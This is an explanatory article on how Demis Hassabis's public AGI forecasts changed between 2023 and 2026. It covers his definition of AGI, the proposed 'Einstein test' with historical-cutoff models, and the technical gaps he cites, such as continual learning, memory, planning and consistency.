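# How Demis Hassabis shortened his AGI forecast between December 2025 and October 2026

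## Who Demis Hassabis is and what he means by AGI

Demis Hassabis is a British artificial-intelligence researcher and a co-founder of DeepMind, the London laboratory that is now Google DeepMind. He has spent his career working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a machine with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. In December 2025 he said AGI was five to ten years away, and by October 2026 he was saying two to three years. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he told the Wall Street Journal, as Kanchwala reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). Both ranges count from the day he spoke, so "five years" in December 2025 means December 2030.

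Demis Hassabis's AGI forecasts get attention partly because he helps lead one of the few laboratories with a serious chance of building it, and partly because he used to be one of the more cautious voices at the top of the industry. At the All-In Summit in September 2025, the host raised the view of Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, who run the rival companies Anthropic and OpenAI, that AGI was only a few years away. Hassabis estimated five to ten years. He also called it "nonsense" to describe the models of the day as "PhD intelligences", according to the transcript in The Singju Post's *AI, Creativity, and a Golden Age of Science* (2025). Given that record, outsiders can learn more from a sharp cut in his forecast than from the same number given by a lifelong enthusiast, though he has a commercial interest because Google sells the technology.

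### From chess to Gemini

Hassabis was a chess prodigy who programmed video games in the 1990s, studied computer science at Cambridge and then earned a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience. In his research, he found that patients with damage to the hippocampus, a brain region essential to memory, had lost the ability to imagine new scenes as well as recall old ones. He told a Stanford audience in May 2026 that he had studied the brain partly to find ideas for algorithms (McDowell, 2026).

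He co-founded DeepMind in 2010 with a two-step business plan to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. By solving intelligence, he meant building AGI. The company started with Atari games, which have clear scores and can be played by a program any number of times. Its system received only the screen's raw pixels, about 20,000 of them. For what felt to Hassabis like six months, it could not win a single point at Pong, but then it began to win. In 2016 a later system, AlphaGo, beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Its thirty-seventh move in the second game was so unlike human play that "move 37" became shorthand in the field for machine originality.

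DeepMind next turned to biology. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and biologists had spent fifty years looking for a way to predict the shape from the chain. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on the about 150,000 structures known from laboratory work, a small dataset by the standards of machine learning. AlphaFold 2 solved the prediction problem in 2020. DeepMind then released predicted structures for about 200 million proteins for free, and Hassabis received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work. He also co-founded and runs Isomorphic Labs, a sister company that applies the approach to drug discovery.

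Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and later merged it with its other AI teams. The combined lab, Google DeepMind, builds Gemini, the model behind most of Google's AI products. Gemini is a large language model, a system that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next and can therefore write, answer questions and work through problems. It also handles images, sound and video. Like nearly all large language models, it uses the Transformer, a neural-network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Hassabis was chief executive of Google DeepMind until his job changed in 2026. The interview archive CEOInterviews.AI, on its page for *#475* (2026), lists him as Chief Scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Chair of Google DeepMind.

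### The definition

Hassabis defines AGI most fully in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation with a senior Google executive. He describes it as "a system that exhibits all the cognitive capabilities the human mind has." He uses the brain as the yardstick because it is the only proof that general intelligence is possible. Minds that evolved for hunting and gathering could also invent the scientific method and build jets. He concedes that no finite system can be the best at everything, so by generality he means the potential to learn almost anything.

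Hassabis's bar for AGI is higher than "human-level" might suggest. He wants a system to match everything the brain's architecture is known to make possible, including the work of Einstein and Ramanujan. A machine that equalled a typical office worker in every respect would not qualify, because most people could not have found general relativity.

"My definition of AGI has never changed," Hassabis said in India in February 2026, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026). The article's headline describes AGI as surpassing human intelligence, which goes further than his quoted definition. His claim is consistent with what he said in July 2025 in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, where he described AGI as matching the brain's cognitive functions and called that a high bar. Kanchwala gives the same definition alongside the October 2026 forecast. A looser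 stated definition therefore does not explain the shorter forecast, though it is harder to know how strictly he would apply the definition to a real system.

Others in the field use looser standards. Under a common one, a system is AGI once it can do most paid work. An agent, meaning an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, might write software and keep accounts well enough to qualify without having a new scientific idea. Amodei has spoken of AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks". This is stricter than Hassabis's definition in requiring AI to outperform people rather than match them, but "almost all tasks" leaves room for gaps, which Hassabis does not allow.

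High test scores do not satisfy him either, for two reasons. The first is what he calls jaggedness, where a system solves very hard problems but fails at easy ones. A Gemini model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, yet Hassabis and Manyika discuss how today's systems can get elementary mathematics wrong when someone rephrases the question. The second is that an exam supplies the questions. Hassabis regards choosing the right question as the hardest part of science, and he ranks posing a conjecture as deep as the Riemann hypothesis well above solving a difficult problem someone else set. By that standard, even the AI disproof in May 2026 of an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős is not enough on its own, because Erdős posed the question.

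Hassabis told Fridman that he would test whether a system had reached AGI by running it through tens of thousands of tasks that people can do, then giving a few hundred of the world's leading experts a month or two to look for an obvious flaw. He would also look for what he called "lighthouse moments", such as the system proposing a new hypothesis in physics or inventing a game as deep and elegant as Go. He wants to see several of these, in more than one domain. Fridman objected that experts would soon take the system's brilliance for granted and focus on some remaining weakness, and that people have obvious weaknesses too. The objection is fair, because no individual has every ability the human mind is capable of, so a search for flaws would also disqualify every person. Hassabis replied that he would look for both consistency across many tasks and striking inventions.

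Hassabis leaves open whether such a system can be built by scaling known methods, which means using more computing power, more data and larger models. He expects today's large models to form the backbone of any AGI, but he told Manyika he would not be surprised if it also took a small number of new ideas as important as the Transformer. Throughout the winter of 2025–26 he named specific abilities he thought were missing, and these directly affect his forecast dates.

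### The Einstein test

The best-known of Hassabis's lighthouse moments is a thought experiment that reporters now call the Einstein test. Researchers train a new model from scratch, using only text written up to a date shortly before a great discovery, and see whether it can make the discovery by itself. An existing model would not work because its training text already contains the discovery. The researchers know the right answer but the new model has never encountered it, so a correct result cannot be recall. According to the account of Hassabis's remarks in Bursa's *Google DeepMind* (2026), the test is meant to separate original knowledge from reproduction.

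Reports of Hassabis's test for AGI differ on the date and the discovery because he has varied them. In an early version, quoted on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, he asked whether a system could come up with relativity from the information Einstein had, but gave no year. Later versions are more specific.

| When | Knowledge up to | What the system must find | Source |
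|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 1900 | Special and general relativity | Lex Fridman Podcast |
| September 2025 | 1901 | Special relativity, as in 1905 | The Singju Post |
| Early 2026 (publication) | 1910 | General relativity, as in 1915 | Hassabis and Manyika |
| February 2026 | 1911 | General relativity, as in 1915 | Asia Business Daily |

Both versions in circulation are accurate, because Hassabis gave 1901 and the work of 1905 in September 2025, then 1911 and general relativity in February 2026. The 1911 version became more common, and press reports were still repeating it in October. Asia Business Daily reports that he gave it at the AI summit in New Delhi, while Zaruko's *The Einstein Test* (2026) places it in an interview in Bangalore on 17 February. He may well have said it in both places.

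The cutoff year changes the difficulty. Special relativity concerns space and time for observers in steady motion, and by 1901 physicists had published the main pieces needed for it, including experiments that had failed to detect the Earth's motion through space. General relativity explains gravity as the curvature of space and time. A model with knowledge up to 1911 would already know special relativity and Einstein's first papers connecting gravity and acceleration. The July 2025 version is by far the hardest of the four because the model must discover both theories from the literature of 1900.

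General relativity is a good target because there was so little evidence that a new theory was needed. Newton's law of gravity fitted almost everything astronomers could measure, apart from a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit. Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in January 2026 that language models cannot yet get from an anomaly like this to an explanation nobody has proposed before. The journalist 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a Chinese account of a feature in the journal Nature, discusses that argument alongside an experiment by Sendhil Mullainathan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Mullainathan and colleagues gave a model a set of simulated planetary systems, all obeying Newton's laws, and looked for the law of gravitation in what it had learned. The model produced a different law for each system, and all of them were wrong.

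### Why a clean run is hard

Several people have now built models of the kind the test needs. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes one with 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. They trained it on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text from before 1931, and they cite Hassabis's question about general relativity as one reason to build such models.

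Much of their trouble came from modern text getting into the data. Archives misdate documents, and a reprint of an old book may carry a recent introduction or footnotes. The team wrote software to filter out anachronisms, but it missed some. An earlier, smaller version of the model could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list New Deal laws. The larger one contains some details of the United Nations and the division of Germany. According to 张, the 1930 model sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly. Such leaks hardly matter in a model built for conversation, but in an Einstein test, a few stray pages on curved space-time could make a pass worthless.

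Old text also exists on paper, so software has to read it from scans. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on the output of conventional scanning software learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised the figure to about 70%. Newer AI transcription is more accurate, but it tends to insert modern facts. Modern influence also leaks in when engineers teach a raw model to answer questions. The team took its first examples from sources such as etiquette manuals and cookbooks, but then used one current Claude model to grade the answers and another as a conversation partner. After this training, the smaller version responded in listicles.

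Examiners may also give away the answer, because they know it. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 and gave it the observations that had puzzled physicists of the period. For general relativity, he also supplied Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift, which is a large part of the insight the test is meant to detect. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of the light quantum, but it mostly failed, imitating the language of old physics without connecting the phenomena. Hassabis's short descriptions of the test include no rule about hints or about how close an answer must be to count.

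A failure would be nearly as hard to interpret. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. A 1911 cut-off would leave less text, and their present collection is almost entirely in English, whereas Einstein published in German. The model that took the test would be far weaker than the ones Hassabis has in mind when he forecasts AGI, and it might fail simply because people before 1911 had not written enough to train a better one.

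## What Hassabis forecast before December 2025

Hassabis had been estimating when AGI would arrive for years before December 2025. In January 2025 he said it was three to five years away, but by mid-March he had lengthened his estimate to five to ten years. He gave the same range in December, in Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025). How far his forecast moved in 2026 therefore depends on which of these estimates it is compared with.

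### A twenty-year project

Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis, was thinking about AGI dates before the company existed. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s* (Wood, 2009) describes a talk on machine superintelligence that Legg gave to about 50 people at Birkbeck College on 31 October 2009. The talk ended with a "Halloween Scenario" for the early 2020s. Legg based the scenario on three assumptions about what would be true by then, so it was closer to a hypothetical than a forecast.

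Hassabis remembers a longer schedule. In early 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that in 2010 the founders had thought of DeepMind as "a 20-year project", which points to AGI around 2030. In a 2026 interview with Harry Stebbings, *Demis Hassabis*, he said the founders had extrapolated the growth of computing power and the progress of algorithms. Legg posted predictions on his blog, where Hassabis says people can still check them. Legg liked to compare the computing curves with a rough count of the brain's neurons and synapses. Hassabis told Patel that AI systems had reached about the right order of magnitude by 2024.

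A projection like this is more reliable for hardware than for ideas, and in 2025 Hassabis was still saying that ideas might be missing. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Legg had long given 2028 as his median forecast, the date by which he thought AGI was as likely as not.

Hassabis joked to Patel that 20-year projects usually stay 20 years away, then said DeepMind's was on track. He told Stebbings much the same two years later. Both accounts are recollections and may be biased by his wish to have been right, but they show which date he had in mind when he gave his forecasts for 2025.

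### From "a few years" to five to ten

On 2 May 2023, at a Wall Street Journal festival, Hassabis said AGI could be "just a few years, maybe within a decade away". Bove (2023) gives the full sentence in *CEO of Google’s DeepMind says we could be ‘just a few years’*, but the headline quotes only the first half, which makes the forecast sound more aggressive than it was. Hassabis also expected "very capable, very general systems" in the next few years and saw no reason for progress to slow.

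He was vaguer with Patel in early 2024, saying there were too many unknowns to give a specific number but that he "wouldn't be surprised" by AGI-like systems within the next decade. Assistants at the time still needed planning, search and memory of much earlier conversations.

Hassabis next gave his shortest numerical range in an interview with Alex Kantrowitz, who writes the newsletter Big Technology. Kantrowitz interviewed him at DeepMind's London offices and published the conversation on 23 January 2025 as *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis* (Kantrowitz, 2025). Hassabis first said AGI was "probably a handful of years away". He then listed what the models lacked: reasoning, hierarchical planning (breaking a large goal into smaller ones), long-term memory, consistent performance, and the ability to invent a scientific hypothesis. When Kantrowitz suggested that this meant a couple of years,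 Hassabis replied, "I think we're probably three to five years away."

At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February, Hassabis did not give Axios (2025) a numerical forecast, but he was surprised that economists and philosophers were not discussing life after AGI more, "given the relatively short timelines". He seems to have given odds elsewhere that year. In a transcript from the newsletter A Letter a Day, the moderator of a later discussion with Amodei reminds Hassabis that he had put the chance of AGI by the end of the decade at 50%.

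Hassabis gave the five-to-ten-year range at a London press briefing, which SAN's *AI matching human intelligence ‘five to ten years away’* dates to Monday 17 March 2025. He was there partly to clarify a comment he had made in Paris that AI was overhyped in the near term. He said he had meant that it would not be a "silver bullet" for everything within a couple of years, and that AGI was "still quite a few years away". ITPro's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis says AI isn’t a ‘silver bullet’* has the longest quotation, in which he said that over the next five to ten years many of the missing capabilities would come to the fore and "we'll start moving towards" AGI.

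Taken literally, that is a forecast of getting closer to AGI, with no arrival date. Reporters took it as a firmer forecast. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind CEO Demis Hassabis predicts first AGI systems within decade*, drawing on CNBC, reported that he expected the first forms of AGI within five to ten years. The accounts also differ on smaller points. ITPro quotes him calling current systems "very impressive", while SAN reports that he called them passive. Whatever he meant on the day, he soon made the firmer forecast himself.

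His main technical worry at the briefing was planning in the real world. An AI system that plans ahead needs a world model, an internal simulation of what its actions will lead to, and errors in the simulation compound. With a 1% error rate, he said, a plan of 50 to 100 steps could end up "50/50". That is about right. If each step has a 99% chance of being correct, independently of the others, the chance that every step is correct is about 61% for 50 steps, 50% for 70 and 37% for 100.

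TIME published its interview with Hassabis, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025), on 27 April. "Maybe we're five to 10 years out," he said. "Some people say shorter. I wouldn't be surprised." He added that it was "like a probability distribution". He probably gave this estimate in March, at about the same time as the briefing. The photographer took his portrait in London on 18 March, the day after the briefing, and the accompanying profile, *Demis Hassabis Is Preparing for AI’s Endgame* (Perrigo, 2025), places the meeting with Hassabis five months after the Nobel announcement of October 2024.

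In the same interview, Perrigo raised the much shorter forecasts of Altman, who expected AGI within Donald Trump's presidential term, and Amodei, who thought it could come as early as 2026. Hassabis answered that people had weakened the definition of AGI, sometimes to raise money. He thought an automated researcher able to contribute meaningfully to AI research was "a few years away", but he expected coding assistants to be very good by the following year.

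He kept to the range for most of 2025. DailyAI's *AGI by 2035?* (2025) reports that he gave it to the American television programme 60 Minutes. In June, Fortune (2025) relayed a WIRED interview in which he called DeepMind "dead on track" to possibly build AGI in that time. Twice between May and July, though, he talked about 2030.

At Google's I/O developer conference on 20 May, Kantrowitz asked Hassabis and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin whether AGI would come before or after 2030. Brin said before. Hassabis smiled and said "just after", and Brin joked that he was "sandbagging", or deliberately setting a low target, according to VentureBeat. In July, Lex Fridman said on his podcast that Hassabis had predicted AGI by 2030. Hassabis corrected this to a "50% chance" within five years, "by 2030 let's say", according to the transcript.

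In December, Axios recalled a remark by Hassabis from earlier in 2025 that AGI could come by 2030. He could have made it on either occasion. Axios covered the first in *Google leaders see AGI arriving around 2030* (2025), but Hassabis chose a date after 2030 that day, so "by 2030" fits the Fridman interview better.

| When | Where | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 May 2023 | Wall Street Journal festival | "just a few years, maybe within a decade" | Bove |
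| Early 2024 | Dwarkesh Patel's podcast | Would not be surprised by AGI-like systems within a decade | Patel |
| 23 January 2025 (publication) | Big Technology | "probably three to five years" | Kantrowitz |
| 17 March 2025 | London briefing | Moving towards AGI over five to ten years | ITPro |
| 27 April 2025 (publication) | TIME | "Maybe we're five to 10 years out" | Perrigo |
| 20 May 2025 | Google I/O | "Just after" 2030 | VentureBeat |
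| June 2025 (publication) | WIRED | Five to ten years | Fortune |
| July 2025 | Lex Fridman's podcast | 50% chance by 2030 | Lex Fridman Podcast |
| September 2025 | All-In Summit | Five to ten years | The Singju Post |

The far end of these ranges stayed about a decade away in 2023, in 2024 and from March to December 2025, so the latest date he allowed for moved back by about a year every year. He had joked about this habit to Patel. The date moved partly because people tend to give round numbers in interviews.

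### Why the January range was shorter

The ranges from January and March 2025 do not overlap. The first ends in January 2030, five years after the Kantrowitz interview, and the second begins in March 2030, five years after the London briefing. Taken at face value, the two forecasts mean that within 53 days Hassabis went from expecting AGI before early 2030 to expecting it later.

He may have changed his mind, but he never said so, and nothing in his technical views suggests it. At I/O in May he thought the field probably needed a couple more big breakthroughs. Axios noted that he had told it the same thing the previous December, before the Kantrowitz interview. If anything, he had become more hopeful, which would be a reason to shorten a forecast. He suggested that reasoning models, which do extra computing before they answer, might already be part of one breakthrough. By July he told Fridman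 it was "kind of 50/50" whether AGI needed new ideas, and about half of DeepMind's resources were going into finding them. When Stebbings asked him in 2026 whether AGI now looked closer than he had thought, he said "Not really".

A stricter definition does not explain the change either. Kantrowitz loosely equated AGI with "human-level" AI in his question, but Hassabis answered using his usual, stricter standard, which he also used in March.

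Definitions help explain why Hassabis's forecast differed from other people's, including that of his co-founder, Shane Legg. Legg separates "minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, from full AGI, which can also achieve exceptional feats such as developing new scientific theories. He gives minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and expects full AGI three to six years later, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. Full AGI is close to what Hassabis means by AGI, and Legg's dates for it, roughly 2031 to 2034, are well within Hassabis's range.

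The explanation that best fits his words is that he had one rough set of odds and described different parts of it. If he thought throughout 2025 that AGI was as likely as not by 2030, "three to five years" would describe the earlier half of the possibilities and "five to ten years" much of the later half, since the two ranges meet at 2030. He told TIME he was thinking of a probability distribution, and he gave Fridman the 50% figure without being asked for odds. His "just after" 2030 is also close to that 50% point.

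These forecasts don't fit together perfectly. A 50% chance of AGI within five years leaves at most a 50% chance that it arrives between five and ten years from now, and less if it might take longer than ten. Someone with those odds should not call five to ten years the likely range or say AGI is "probably" three to five years away.

Some of this is probably how people talk in interviews. Kantrowitz had offered "a couple years", and Hassabis said "three to five" to mean longer than that. In March he was explaining a comment about hype to a room of journalists, so a cautious number suited the occasion. At I/O he was choosing between two options on stage, next to Google's co-founder. He had little reason in any of these settings to work out consistent probabilities.

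Most likely, Hassabis put roughly even odds on AGI by 2030 for most of 2025, and January's "three to five years" was a loose way of saying so. He may really have lengthened his forecast, but the only evidence for that is the change in the numbers. "Five to ten years" is still the fair starting point for comparing his public statements, because he used it repeatedly from March to December. It may make him sound more cautious than he was, because the middle of that range in December 2025 fell in 2033, about three years after the date he had given even odds in July.

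## December 2025 to February 2026: from five to ten years to five to eight

On 4 December 2025 Hassabis repeated his usual range in an interview with Axios co-founder Mike Allen at the Axios AI summit in San Francisco. "We're definitely not there now," he said of AGI, though he also called it "quite close" and put it "like 5 to 10 years away". Axios reported that recent advances in Gemini had prompted a "code red" at Google's rival OpenAI, so his caution was not a response to Google's models falling behind.

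Hassabis expected AGI to require at least more scaling. He guessed that it would also take one or two breakthroughs of "Transformer level or AlphaGo level", which are bigger than the inventions laboratories make all the time, including those that keep scaling going. Both of his examples were almost ten years old. If breakthroughs of that size come once or twice a decade, needing one or two more is consistent with his forecast of five to ten years, although he did not say he had worked out the range this way. TeamDay's summary of the interview, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*, lists continual learning, long-term planning and consistency among the abilities he thought were missing.

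He discussed the same topics that month with the mathematician Hannah Fry on Google DeepMind's podcast. Another TeamDay summary, *Demis Hassabis*, dates the episode to 16 December. The lab still split its effort about evenly between scaling and innovation, as he had told Fridman in July. "My betting is you're going to need both to get to AGI," he said, according to Versolexis's transcript. The split is a hedge and does not mean he thought the two approaches equally likely to succeed.

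Fry asked how Gemini 3 could have improved so much when many people had expected scaling to hit a wall. Hassabis said DeepMind had never seen a wall. He said returns were diminishing, because each new model no longer doubled the previous one's scores on every test, but he placed progress somewhere between exponential growth and a standstill. He was less worried than others about a shortage of training text, because models could write new examples in subjects like coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers.

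He mentioned his forecast only in passing, while complaining, as he had in Paris, that people were not discussing AGI enough, "given that even our timelines are 5 to 10 years". He treated the range as DeepMind's working assumption and did not argue for it.

### Davos

Hassabis kept to the five-to-ten-year range in January. The description of The Tech Download's podcast episode *How DeepMind Plans to Reach AGI Safely* (2026), published on 15 January, says he "still sees a 5–10 year window". He then discussed AGI on stage with Dario Amodei at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, in a session that Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) dates to 20 January.

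*AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Hassabis said in this session there was a 50% chance of AGI within the decade. In the transcript published by the World Economic Forum, the figure comes from the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist. She reminded him that a year earlier he had given a 50% chance by the end of the decade, and asked if he stood by it. "I think I'm still on the same kind of timeline," he answered. Later in the session he mentioned "my timelines of like five to 10 years away", the only estimate he put into numbers himself.

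The two answers are inconsistent, much as his 2025 estimates were. Five years from January 2026 is January 2031, so his range began after the date by which he had just agreed there was an even chance of AGI.

Amodei expected AGI much sooner than Hassabis, who argued that coding and mathematics are easier to automate than the natural sciences because a computer can check the results. Testing a prediction about a new compound may require a laboratory experiment, which takes time. Hassabis also thought one or two ingredients for AGI might still be missing.

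The main uncertainty for both men was whether AI could take over the work of improving AI. If models write the code and run the research that produce better models, progress could speed up sharply. Hassabis said nobody knew yet whether this loop could run without people, and that in some fields this might require AGI. At the end of the session he said that if self-improvement did not "deliver the goods on its own", the field would need other ideas to work, such as world models and continual learning. He was therefore allowing that researchers might find the missing pieces themselves or that AI might speed up the search.

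He gave his fullest account of those pieces that week in a live interview, which Kantrowitz (2026) published on 29 January as *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*. He listed continual learning, better memory, more efficient use of the context window (the text a model can work with at one time), and better long-term reasoning and planning. He was unsure whether scaling alone could supply them, but said that, if pushed, he would bet on needing one or two big innovations as well.

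Kahn grouped Hassabis with Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who thinks large language models will never reach human-level intelligence. But Hassabis disagreed with LeCun by name in the Kantrowitz interview, because he expected foundation models (general-purpose models such as Gemini) to be at least a key component of AGI. Kahn also quoted him as saying that current systems were "nowhere near" AGI. In the interview, Hassabis used that phrase about a particular standard, the ability to found a new theory of physics or a new genre of art. It need not mean he had retreated from "quite close" in December, because a system whose abilities are far from that standard could still reach it in five or ten years if progress is fast enough.

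In Davos, Hassabis made his definition of AGI more demanding. After listing the cognitive abilities, he told Kantrowitz he would add "physical intelligence", the bodily control athletes show, and said robotics was still well short of it. He told Minton Beddoes the same, and said hardware might limit how fast such systems could improve themselves. Four weeks later in Bangalore, he defined AGI by cognitive abilities alone. If he meant the physical requirement seriously, it is a reason for a longer forecast, because robots take time to build and test.

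*Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*, Kantrowitz's longer version of the interview, includes a remark that readers could mistake for a much shorter AGI forecast. Kantrowitz asked whether heavy spending on AI might end in a collapse. Hassabis replied that AI would clearly be the most transformative technology in history and that only the timing was in question: "Is it two years or five years?" He did not mention AGI in that answer, and earlier in the conversation he had said AGI was five to ten years away.

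### Continual learning

Hassabis spoke about continual learning more often than any other missing ability. A language model stores what it has learned in its parameters, or weights. During training, software compares the model's prediction of the next word in a text with the actual word, then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Over a huge number of repetitions, the weights come to hold grammar, facts and skills. Engineers then stop training and release the model. "They're kind of frozen and put out into the world," Hassabis said in New Delhi, as Mathrubhumi (2026) reported.

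A frozen model uses its weights to calculate every answer, but nothing a user types changes them. If an accountant corrects its reading of a tax rule on Monday, the model can apply the correction for the rest of that conversation. In a new conversation on Tuesday, it starts from the same weights and may repeat the mistake.

Companies have practical reasons to keep the weights fixed. Millions of people share one set, so a change made for one person would affect everyone and might expose private information. Testers also check a particular set of weights for safety, and their results may not hold once the weights change.

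A deeper technical problem is what researchers call catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new can destroy what a model already knows. A toy model with two weights shows how this happens. The model multiplies each of its two inputs by the corresponding weight and adds the results. Suppose it has learned to output 1 when the inputs are 1 and 0, and its weights are 1 and 0. It must now learn to output 0 when both inputs are 1, but it currently outputs 1. Because the two inputs are equal, training lowers both weights by the same amount, until they reach 0.5 and −0.5. The model now gets the new case right, but its output for the old one has fallen from 1 to 0.5.

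Weights of 1 and −1 would have answered both questions correctly, so the model could have learned the new skill without losing the old one. Training missed that solution because it used only the new example, which did nothing to preserve the old skill. Large models can lose skills the same way, since each of their billions of weights can affect many skills. A model that trains only on hospital records for a month may get worse at contract law.

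Engineers can reduce the damage by mixing old examples in with the new ones, but then they have to store the old data and keep processing it. They can also hold the weights that matter most for old skills nearly fixed, which limits how much the model can learn. Both methods help when a company updates a model every few months, but neither easily produces a model that learns safely and continuously from every conversation.

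Hassabis told Kantrowitz that DeepMind's best past work on the problem was AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo that learned board games from scratch by playing against itself. He warned that games are much easier than "the messy real world". A game has a definite winner, so the program always gets a clear signal of whether a new idea worked, and it can play as many more games as needed to refresh old skills. A chatbot gets no score at the end of a conversation, and the person correcting it may be wrong.

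The week before, Google had released Personal Intelligence, a feature Hassabis described as "baby steps" towards a model that adapts to its user. He wanted to go beyond placing a person's data in the context window and change the model itself over time. "That technique has not been cracked yet," he said.

### Memory and the context window

The context window is a frozen model's closest equivalent to working memory. It holds the user's question, any supplied documents and the conversation so far. The model can use everything in it, but the contents are lost when the conversation ends unless other software has saved them.

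Making the window longer is expensive. In the standard Transformer design, the model compares each token with every token before it to determine which earlier words are relevant to the current one. A text of 1,000 tokens requires about half a million comparisons. A text of a million tokens is a thousand times longer but requires about 500 billion comparisons, a million times as many. Engineers have found shortcuts, but longer texts still take more money and time to process, and a model may overlook a detail in a very long document.

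Hassabis told Kantrowitz that models needed longer context windows, then corrected himself and said "more efficient" ones. He wanted systems to keep only what is important, as the brain does. heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO* attributes this contrast to AI treating all the information in its context equally. That is slightly too strong, because a Transformer gives some words more weight than others. It is still inefficient, because it has to process all of them to determine which ones matter.

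Choosing what to keep is hard because a detail's importance often becomes clear only later. Suppose a homeowner tells an AI assistant in March that a water pipe runs behind the kitchen wall. The remark looks trivial until September, when the homeowner asks where to drill. The assistant might have lost the remark if it saved only a short summary, but saving every remark would also have stored thousands of useless details.

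Saved notes also work better for facts than for skills. Software can store the position of a pipe and put it back in the context window when needed, but it is much harder to write down what a plumber has learned from ten years of working on old houses. So better memory would solve only part of the problem that Hassabis wanted continual learning to solve.

### Long-term planning

Hassabis explained planning to Kantrowitz with the example of a student who spends four years on a degree to have a better job in ten. People make plans like this "quite effortlessly", he said, while AI systems could manage only "short-term plans over one timescale". The student plans over several timescales at once. The wish for a career leads to a choice of subject, then of courses, and eventually to an essay due on Friday. If the student fails an exam, part of the plan has to change, but the overall aim can stay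 the same.

A computer cannot plan years ahead by checking every possibility. With ten options at each step, there are 100 billion billion possible 20-step plans. AlphaGo handled a similar problem in Go by combining a neural network with a search program. The network picked out a few promising moves, and the search program explored where they might lead. Hassabis told Fry that DeepMind was trying to build something like this on top of language models, using the model's general knowledge to guide a search for good plans.

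However, AlphaGo had a great advantage because the rules of Go describe exactly what each move does to the board. No such rules exist for a career or a building project, so a system has to rely on its world model, with the compounding errors that Hassabis had described in March 2025.

This is why he talked so much about video. A program that can generate a realistic clip of water pouring into a glass has learned something about how liquids behave. DeepMind's Genie 3 goes further by generating a world that a person can move around in. According to the transcript in IISc's *FIRESIDE CHAT* (2026), he said in Bangalore that these worlds stayed coherent for only about a minute, and he thought extending that time would take four or five years.

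Looking realistic is also a weak test of whether a model has learned physics. Hassabis told Fry that DeepMind was building a physics benchmark from simple scenes, such as balls rolling down tracks, to check whether its models obeyed Newton's laws of motion. The models obeyed them only approximately, so the results could fool a casual viewer but were not accurate enough for a robot to rely on. DeepMind had also started placing an AI agent called SIMA inside worlds generated by Genie. This could give the agent an endless supply of practice tasks, but if the physics in those worlds is wrong, the agent will practise the wrong thing.

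### Consistency

Hassabis calls this lack of consistency jaggedness. He told Fry in December, and said again in India, that models can win gold at olympiads but still make elementary mistakes. Panda (2026), in *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, quotes him as saying that models are very good at some things and very poor at others, "including sometimes the same thing". He also told Fry he was surprised that language models could not yet play a decent game of chess.

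Some of these failures come from the way a model receives its input. Software first splits text into tokens and replaces each one with a number. "Committee" may become one or two numbers, which don't show that the word has nine letters or two Ts. To count the letters, the model has to rely on what it has learned about the word's spelling. It can miscount them and still explain what a committee does. Hassabis gave letter counting as an example, and said engineers could fix such causes one at a time and then "see what's left".

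He thought the way models use extra thinking time was harder to fix. Reasoning models did not reliably spend it checking their work. He compared a model to someone having a bad day who says the first thing that comes to mind. He told Fry that "maybe we're only 50% of the way there" on making good use of thinking time.

Models were also poor at estimating how likely they were to be wrong. AlphaFold gives a confidence score with each protein structure it predicts, and Fry asked whether Gemini could do the same. A language model does calculate a probability for each next token, but Hassabis pointed out that this is different from confidence in a whole statement. Token probabilities also depend on how many ways there are to phrase a statement, so a false sentence can contain more probable tokens than a true one. Without a good measure of its own uncertainty, a model will sometimes invent an answer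 when it should decline to give one.

Average test scores can hide this sort of weakness. A model that gets 95% of questions right may be missing only the hardest 5%, or it may be failing at random on easy questions. An employer could work around failures on the hardest questions, but would have to check all of the model's work if it failed at random.

### Inventing new hypotheses

Hassabis distinguished scientific invention, which his Einstein test is meant to measure, from the other gaps. He repeated in Davos that coming up with a question or a theory was much harder than solving an existing problem, and told Kantrowitz, "Doesn't matter how many Erdős problems you solve."

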